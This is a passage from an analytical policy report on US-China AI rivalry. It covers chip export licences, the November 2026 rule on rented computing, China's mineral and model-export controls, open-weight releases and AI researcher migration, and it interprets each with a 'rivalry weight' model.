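In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip has the same total processing performance as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than the H100. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips of this class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Washington collects a 25 per cent import tariff by routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States on their way to China, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

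In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the breakdown as of 11 May. The 21 applications covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, and approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD.

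The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Either BIS considers these ties unimportant or it doesn't think H200s would make the Chinese army much more dangerous. Either possibility weakens the claim that Washington previously banned chips of this class to protect itself militarily. But BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips the companies asked for, and its spokesperson said the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

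An approval also does not guarantee a sale. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips, and gave no reason.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

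A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its data there, trains a model and downloads the result, so no chip enters China. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, here equal to about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to several data centres that operate as one, so operators cannot evade it by splitting the work. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now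 need licences, because the US government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on.

The text of the rule supports two accounts of its purpose. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes it as meant to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). That aim covers medical models as well as military ones. But AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), also from Reuters, reports an exemption for the systems of online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department said do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems earn Chinese companies a great deal of money, so a government trying to deny China every gain would have had no reason to exempt them.

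American politicians describe the rule as a way to stay ahead. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". But Moolenaar did not write the rule, and such praise requires no sacrifice.

### China's mineral controls

In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips and infrared equipment. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American memory rule, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and other products. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended the Entity List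 to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, Beijing added five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products that contain them. It also said it would review individually exports of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

The dates support the one-sided reading, in which China's controls are mainly responses to American ones. But Beijing had clearly prepared the measures in advance, and the October version reached much further than the American rule it followed.

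Mineral bans are weak evidence of China's rivalry weight *s* (how heavily it counts an American gain as its own loss), because they cost China little. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would lower American GDP by $3.4 billion. If China gave up $100 million in sales (an assumed figure), the ban would be worthwhile for China at any *s* above 0.03. The estimate depends on how quickly American companies could find other suppliers, but even if the loss were a tenth as large, the threshold would be only about 0.3.

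After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late 2025, China suspended the October measures and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year, and Washington suspended its ownership rule and lowered some tariffs. Each side gave up a means of hurting the other in return for relief, and if both expected to gain, they can't both have had *s* = 1. But the extension of November 2026 lasts only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The separate suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony ends on 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licences of April 2025 were never part of the truce, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. Beijing has kept the controls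 available for bargaining, as Washington did when it linked the H20's return to supplies of Chinese magnets.

### A "paucity of orders"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He linked this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, but said the Chinese were probably many years behind. His account suggests that Chinese companies did not want the H200s.

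Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government was holding back imports. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, despite demand from technology companies (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the American controls.

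The size of the stockpile is uncertain. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter would amount to only 96,000 H200s. Unless the count of 600,000 is too high, most of those chips must have been sold in other quarters or remain unsold. Whatever the exact number, orders are scarce because companies have little reason to order chips that they can't bring home.

Beijing had done the same with the H20. Within weeks of the chip's return to China in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in it, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Neither refusal harmed America much. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, of which Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent. Beijing was more likely protecting the market for Chinese chips and limiting its exposure to a supplier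 that Washington had already cut off once. It would have had both reasons to refuse the chips even if *s* were zero.

### What the controls cost each side

Nobody has a reliable total for the American losses. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that export controls aimed at Chinese customers had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion. That figure measures how investors reacted, and it covers many goods besides AI chips. Nvidia expected the H20 ban to reduce its sales by about $8 billion in the following quarter, on top of the $4.5 billion charge.

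The licence figures give a rough loss of $63 billion for 2026, based on about 2.5 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell but BIS did not approve, at the assumed price of $25,000 each. The true loss is probably much smaller because companies may ask for more than they expect to sell, Beijing would have turned away many of the chips, and TSMC can use the same factories to make chips for other customers. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year with hardly any sales to China. The loss from the H20 was harder to avoid because Nvidia had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers for it.

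China's losses are even harder to measure in money. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS later approved equalled more than four years of Huawei's production at that rate. Kessler runs the controls and has an interest in showing that they work. But the head of DeepSeek also said the chip bans were his company's main problem. Kahl's estimate that Chinese companies have about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power is also consistent with a severe shortage.

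Because these figures are so uncertain, the tests give only wide ranges. Suppose the controls cost America $10 billion a year in profits. If China loses $20 billion, the controls are worthwhile only for a government with *s* above 0.5. If China loses $100 billion, any *s* above 0.1 is enough. If American officials also expect the controls to avert $5 billion of harm to America, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.05.

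A licensed sale sets an upper limit on *s*. If American profits and tariff revenue from the H200s came to $2 billion, and the chips were worth $4 billion more to the Chinese buyers than they paid, Washington would have allowed the sales only if its *s* was below 0.5. The limit would be 0.8 if the Chinese gain were $2.5 billion, and at $2 billion or less the sales would not rule out any value of *s*.

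### Selling as a way of competing

Supporters of the sales say they keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it, and Sacks has made a similar argument. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument could still be right.

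If it is right, the H200 sales may no longer set an upper limit on *s*. Suppose, in the example above, that Chinese dependence is worth another $2 billion to America and will cost China $1 billion in the long run. America then gains $4 billion and China $3 billion, so even a government with *s* = 1 would sell. The H200 decision therefore can't refute the zero-sum reading on its own, although Kahl treats it as evidence of a more relaxed attitude.

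But Washington approved a quarter of the chips and charged 25 per cent on top, which makes Chinese alternatives more attractive. A government that mainly wanted Chinese dependence would not have sold on those terms. Officials seem to have wanted the revenue and some influence over Chinese developers, while still worrying about what Chinese laboratories would do with the chips.

The two governments' combined behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a purely zero-sum contest. If both had *s* = 1 and agreed about the consequences, each would want any sale that the other wanted to block, but in 2026 both restricted the same trade. They may have disagreed about who would benefit. More likely, Washington restricted it because it feared more capable Chinese AI, and Beijing did so because it feared relying on a supplier that could cut it off.

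### Allies and countries in between

The Netherlands and Japan did not move first to restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China, as America's allies would have wanted to do if they were competing with China as a bloc. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. In early 2023 both governments reached an understanding with Washington. Later that year Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's less advanced machines. ASML continued to sell older machines to China, which accounted for more than a third of its revenue in 2024.

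American senators evidently consider this insufficient. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions bills that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chip makers. Senators would not need to compel governments that shared their view of China. In the model, if an ally avoids an American penalty *a* by imposing a ban, the ban shows only that the ally's *s* exceeds (*c* − *a*)/*d*, which may be zero.

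Pressure explains only part of what the Dutch did. Dutch intelligence agencies have long warned of Chinese espionage against the country's chip industry, which gives the government its own reason for caution. In September 2024 the government also took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that Washington had been controlling directly. This changed little for Chinese buyers, so the government probably cared most about making the licensing decisions itself.

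The Southeast Asian countries named in the November 2026 rule have tried to do business with both the United States and China. Malaysia hosts data centres that serve Chinese customers, and since July 2025 it has also required permits to re-export American AI chips. Singapore has investigated whether companies falsely declared where servers were going, which is an offence under its own law whoever the final customer is. Neither government has shown a wish to hold China back. The rule exempts American companies that operate data centres in the five countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. This exemption was not needed to slow China, unless Washington trusts American companies more to keep the chips out of Chinese hands.

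### The Treasury, the Commerce Department and Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be a crime under American law. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable rules. CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

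The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported by ABC News, Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American agents then inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singaporean police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. But Commerce never put Megaspeed on the Entity List. On 12 November 2026, Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The rule on rented chips followed four days later.

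Bessent blamed the Commerce Department, saying that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that Commerce "has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, 2026). He also said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s". Taken literally, this would exclude the H200s that BIS had licensed, but a week later Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy.

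Trump told reporters that one of the two departments wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were fine. The departments also disagree about who wrote the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing the rule and might use it to answer the department's critics.

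This makes it risky to infer a single American *s* from any one decision. If Bessent's account is right, a lenient department left the gap open while four others wanted at least one offender listed. The rule then appeared within a week of a scandal, although China's capabilities and intentions had not changed that week. It also appeared on the day Trump left for the Shenzhen summit, and AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the affair had discredited the case for selling chips to China, because Nvidia and Huang had been the main advocates of those sales. The long delay is better evidence than the sudden rule. For about 18 months the administration neither enforced nor replaced the diffusion rule, and billions of dollars' worth of chips went to data centres that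 Chinese AI companies used. A government that counted every Chinese gain as an American loss would have been very unlikely to allow that.

### Telling denial from self-protection

Washington might want to deny China progress in AI generally, or only to protect itself against particular dangers. The licences BIS grants and refuses could help show which. If BIS refused sales to hospitals, weather services and car makers as often as sales to companies that work for the Chinese army, general denial would be the better explanation. Mast's disclosure names buyers and quantities, but the reasons for each refusal would be more useful.

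Engineers can build chips that report their location, and data centres can let inspectors check who is using the chips and for what. If Washington still refused sales to China after such safeguards had proved reliable, it would probably be objecting to Chinese progress itself.

How the threshold changes over time may be the most practical evidence, because anyone can follow it. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger, such as the training of models that can design bioweapons, should stay at the computing power that makes the danger real, and tighten as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to preserve a lead, the limit should rise whenever America gets better chips, so that China stays a step behind. Trump approved the H200 only after Nvidia had moved on to more powerful chips, and Bessent calls it "second tier", which fits the second pattern. If Washington lets China buy today's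 best chips once Nvidia has replaced them, without asking for new safeguards, it is managing its lead. That would imply some rivalry but not *s* = 1, since a government that counted China's gains in full as its own losses would have no reason to allow the sales, unless it believed they hurt China more than they helped.

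## Open-weight model releases and China's draft export catalogue

A government can stop a chip at the border, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model the day it appears, adapt it and build products on it, and a Chinese company can do the same with an American model. As with sales, a zero-sum government should stop any release from which its rival gains more (*h*) than its own country does (*g*), and a government that allows a release must have a rivalry weight *s* below *g*/*h*. The American and Chinese governments have both let releases continue, but this is evidence of a low *s* only if the rival gains a lot and officials could have intervened.

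### What developers gain by giving models away

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its free reasoning model R1. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the attention showed Chinese start-ups that releasing open models could attract investors and staff. Larger companies can earn money from open models indirectly, since a foreign business that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models may later rent Alibaba's cloud servers. Scarce chips are another reason to publish weights. A company with too few chips to serve its users and train its next model at the same time can let customers run the published model on their own hardware.

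Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that Meta loses little revenue by releasing its models openly, because selling access to them is not its business, and that doing so helps it avoid having to build its products on a competitor's closed system. He also argued that secrecy would not keep models from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive, and if he is right, *h* is small.

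Free models also take business from companies that charge for theirs, so releasing them can hurt a rival country as well as help it. Suppose Chinese releases bring China $1 billion a year and save American users $5 billion, while American AI companies lose $2 billion in profits. America gains a net $3 billion, and Beijing would allow the releases only if its *s* were below a third. If the American companies lose $4 billion, the limit rises to 1 and the releases no longer rule out any value of *s*. If they lose $6 billion, America is worse off, and even a wholly zero-sum government in Beijing would welcome the releases. This last case requires many of the lost customers to be outside the United States, because when an American company cuts its prices at home, its American customers keep the money it loses.

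### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for most commercial uses. In China, Zhipu released a small model, ChatGLM-6B, in March 2023, and Alibaba released the first Qwen model in August. But Chinese researchers were still learning from American models. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi model of November 2023, and a year later Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

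DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many expensive chips. Since then the largest open releases have been Chinese.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | February 2023 | Up to 65 billion |
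| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | Up to 405 billion |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Up to 117 billion |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | More than 2 trillion |

Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. A Chinese official put downloads of all Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion as of July 2026 (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). These totals are a poor guide to relative popularity because they cover different periods and numbers of developers, and because automated systems download the same file repeatedly. Comparisons within one website are more reliable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17 per cent of downloads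 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, while American developers had about 16 per cent.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. In December 2026 the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore learn little from downloading them, although smaller American companies save money by using them. This makes Beijing's tolerance of releases weaker evidence against zero-sum behaviour than Washington's tolerance of Llama in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind and had more to gain.

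### American policy on open models

American officials considered restricting open weights, but in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised against doing so for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, even though the administration was withholding chips from China.

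It may have thought that Llama helped China much less than chips would. It also had legal reasons for restraint, since American export rules have long exempted published information and the Constitution protects free speech. The decision therefore suggests that *s* is below 1, but not how far below.

The Trump administration actively encouraged open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers choose between open and closed release, but promised a supportive environment for open models, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The administration argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It also told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. An administration with a high rivalry weight could have adopted all of these policies to get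 foreigners to use American models instead of Chinese ones.

By 2026, Congress was worried about Americans using Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the subject, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They named Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, called the trend a security risk, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

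The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Other private companies could keep using Qwen. The first recommendation is what a government would do to protect itself from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier. The second would also help China, because Chinese developers could download the new American models. It would have little appeal to someone who counted every Chinese gain as a loss, unless the aim was to take users from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

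### Beijing praises openness and discusses limits

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese weights would remain free. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and controllability, and the phrase about open source goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

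Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been holding closed-door talks since June on limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, published four days after Xi's speech, that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

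The companies chose to release their models, but the government let them. Webster points out that Beijing can stop a release by legal or other means, so officials evidently did not consider the weights of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state watches China's internet closely and the most capable models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

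### What the October draft covers

China's catalogue of controlled technologies separates prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, from restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Fourteen of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

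The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on "core data" (which Chinese law defines as data vital to national security and the economy), and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. An equally capable agent built for ordinary customers would only be restricted. Other restricted items include AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some AI chip designs, and the fast links that connect chips in large computing clusters.

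Most of the attention went to large models. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it would qualify because Rong ranks it in the top ten. The computing threshold, the same one the Biden administration chose for closed models, is high. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,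 a thirtieth of the threshold.

China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the export controls apply when technology moves abroad, and that a foreigner who only uses a model over the internet does not receive the technology (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the controls |
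| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Licenses abroad what it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished version on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for published work therefore covers V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Baidu could still sell online access to ERNIE 5.0. For new open releases, the ministry promises that an automatic licence will in practice let companies export as soon as they file.

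### Registration and the wait for a final version

The licensing system will begin only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but a registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. They must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The rule also covers exports that were already under way.

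The public could comment until 15 November 2026, and no final version had appeared by 5 December. Such a wait is not unusual. The ministries proposed the previous revision on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They published the result on 15 July, the date on the translation of MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). At that pace, the new catalogue would be ready around the end of April 2027.

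DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, were the first developers known to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced this on 22 October in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* and said both had completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account was trying to calm fears that China was closing itself off. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes its assurance that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (Cailianshe, 2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered some forthcoming models as well as recent ones.

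The notice calls for companies to register but sets no test that they could fail, so headlines about the two companies being "cleared" overstated what the registrations meant. The registrations are also little evidence of how officials would use a power to refuse. MiniMax's is more informative, because the ministry heard about unreleased models and, as far as outsiders know, did not object. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's newest weights were also available by 22 October. Officials had consulted Zhipu, among other companies, about limits in the summer.

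### Withholding technology or licensing it

The first reason to see the draft as a step towards withholding is its top-ten condition. Like Washington's limits on chips for China, the condition moves as the technology advances instead of staying fixed at the point where a particular danger begins. A model in the top ten today will drop out as better ones appear, and the ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. In a second Global Times article, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an unnamed solar executive describes the strategy for that industry as opening up mature technologies while safeguarding advanced ones. In the same article, the economist Cui Fan says the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge Chinese technology.

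The ministry says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025, would receive extra help with exports needed for joint work, so the recipient's identity does matter. Under the final rules, developers would also have to file for a licence before a release, and the ministry could delay the filing without announcing a ban. Previously, officials would have had to intervene to stop a release.

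Even so, the draft's lenient provisions do not fit a government that mainly wants to hold America back. Publishing weights helps America more widely than any other kind of export, because every American laboratory gets them at once and free. Yet the draft makes publication easy, while requiring an ordinary licence for a private deal with a single foreign customer. It requires no licence for online access, which lets American companies use a restricted model without running it themselves.

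Beijing seems keenest to prevent the loss of whole companies. Manus, which built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong sees the draft as a continuation of this policy, and the registration rule does cover changes of control. Meta would have acquired the engineers and their unpublished methods along with the product. Blocking the sale kept that know-how from an American company, which is some evidence of rivalry, but a government that only wanted to keep a promising industry at home would have blocked it too.

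The safety motive explains part of the list. The ministry says it fears that terrorists or other non-state groups could use malicious-code systems to attack infrastructure, a danger that would worry even a government with *s* at zero. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made Beijing alarmed about cyberattacks. Safety explains the 2-trillion-parameter threshold much less well, since a large model may be harmless and a small one may be good at hacking.

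A licensing system that lets most releases continue is the better description on present evidence, but the registrations add little support for it. Beijing wanted to reassure foreign customers in October, so it would probably have let the first companies through whatever it planned for later. If the chance of that was 95 per cent under a permissive system and 80 per cent under a plan to withhold, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the registrations would raise a 50 per cent probability of a permissive system to only 54 per cent.

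A much better test will come when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that outperforms the best American ones, because *h* will then be large. Suppose Beijing would grant the licence promptly with a probability of 0.8 if its system is permissive and 0.2 if it plans to withhold. A prompt licence would then raise the probability that the system is permissive from 50 to 80 per cent. A refusal might never become public, since an official can discourage a company by telephone. Outsiders can still measure how long developers wait between offering a model online and publishing its weights, and whether the wait grows after the catalogue takes effect. They would have to allow for companies that close their models simply to earn more, as American ones have.

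If Beijing starts refusing licences, the kinds of model it blocks could indicate its motive. Blocking only models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities would be consistent with self-protection. Rivalry with America would be the likelier reason if Beijing also blocked a leading translation or weather-forecasting model but would still let companies share it with friendly countries.

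## Migration of AI researchers and the policies that steer it

Migration is one of the few parts of AI competition in which one country's gain can directly be another's loss. A researcher who moves from Beijing to California stops working in Beijing, whereas China and the United States can both use a model once its weights are public. Since researchers choose their own employers, the evidence of how governments behave comes mostly from visa rules and recruitment offers.

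### Counting researchers

One way to measure migration is to look up the education and employer of each author with a paper accepted at a leading AI conference. The Global AI Talent Tracker, published in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, did this for 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019. It treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counted as American. Conference lists also miss people whose employers do not let them publish, a growing problem as companies keep more of their research secret.

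Professional profiles cover far more people. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses data from the company Zeki on 658,000 people in 21 countries who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. China is not one of the 21. People often update their profiles long after they move, and Zeki assumes that anyone without a newer entry has not moved, so the latest moves are the most likely to be missing.

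Affiliation histories follow each person from one institution to the next. Zegart and Johnston, in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, preferred them to snapshots of affiliations at a single point in time because histories show who went abroad and came back. In a snapshot, a researcher who took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then returned to China looks the same as one who never left. But the results depend heavily on whose histories the analyst collects. For example, a sample of people who have worked for a Chinese company will consist mostly of people who live in China.

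### Who stayed, who left and who never came

In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 29 per cent of authors had taken their first degree in China and 20 per cent in the United States. Of these Chinese-origin authors, 56 per cent were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated the study for 2022, nearly half of the authors were of Chinese origin. The share of all authors at American institutions had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 to 28 per cent.

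The 2022 study does not include the number of Chinese-origin authors working in America, but it can be estimated from other figures. In 2019, 27 per cent of the authors at American institutions were of Chinese origin. In 2022 it was 38 per cent, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA. Multiplying these figures by the American shares of the sample (59 and 42 per cent) puts Chinese-origin authors in America at about 16 per cent of the sample in both years. Since the Chinese-origin group had grown so much, the proportion of it working in America must have fallen from over half to about a third. NeurIPS accepted almost twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the number of leading Chinese researchers in America probably still rose, but more slowly than the number in China.

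Most Chinese-origin researchers already in America stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traced the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent. The result is still striking because these researchers had lived through visa delays, border searches of their devices and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

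Six years may be too short a period, however. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, a small project still in its test phase, used the publication profiles of 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations and found that decisions to return tend to come after a lag of seven to ten years. If that is right, some of the 87 may still leave.

The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026, and could establish affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China.

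The Hoover study's 70.3 per cent and Carnegie's 87 per cent are compatible because they describe different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in America in 2019, while the Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, so its figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. Someone who left China for Google and stayed there could be in the first sample but would almost never be in the second. The Hoover study is better evidence that China can now train leading researchers itself. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had never held a foreign affiliation.

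### The 89 per cent fall

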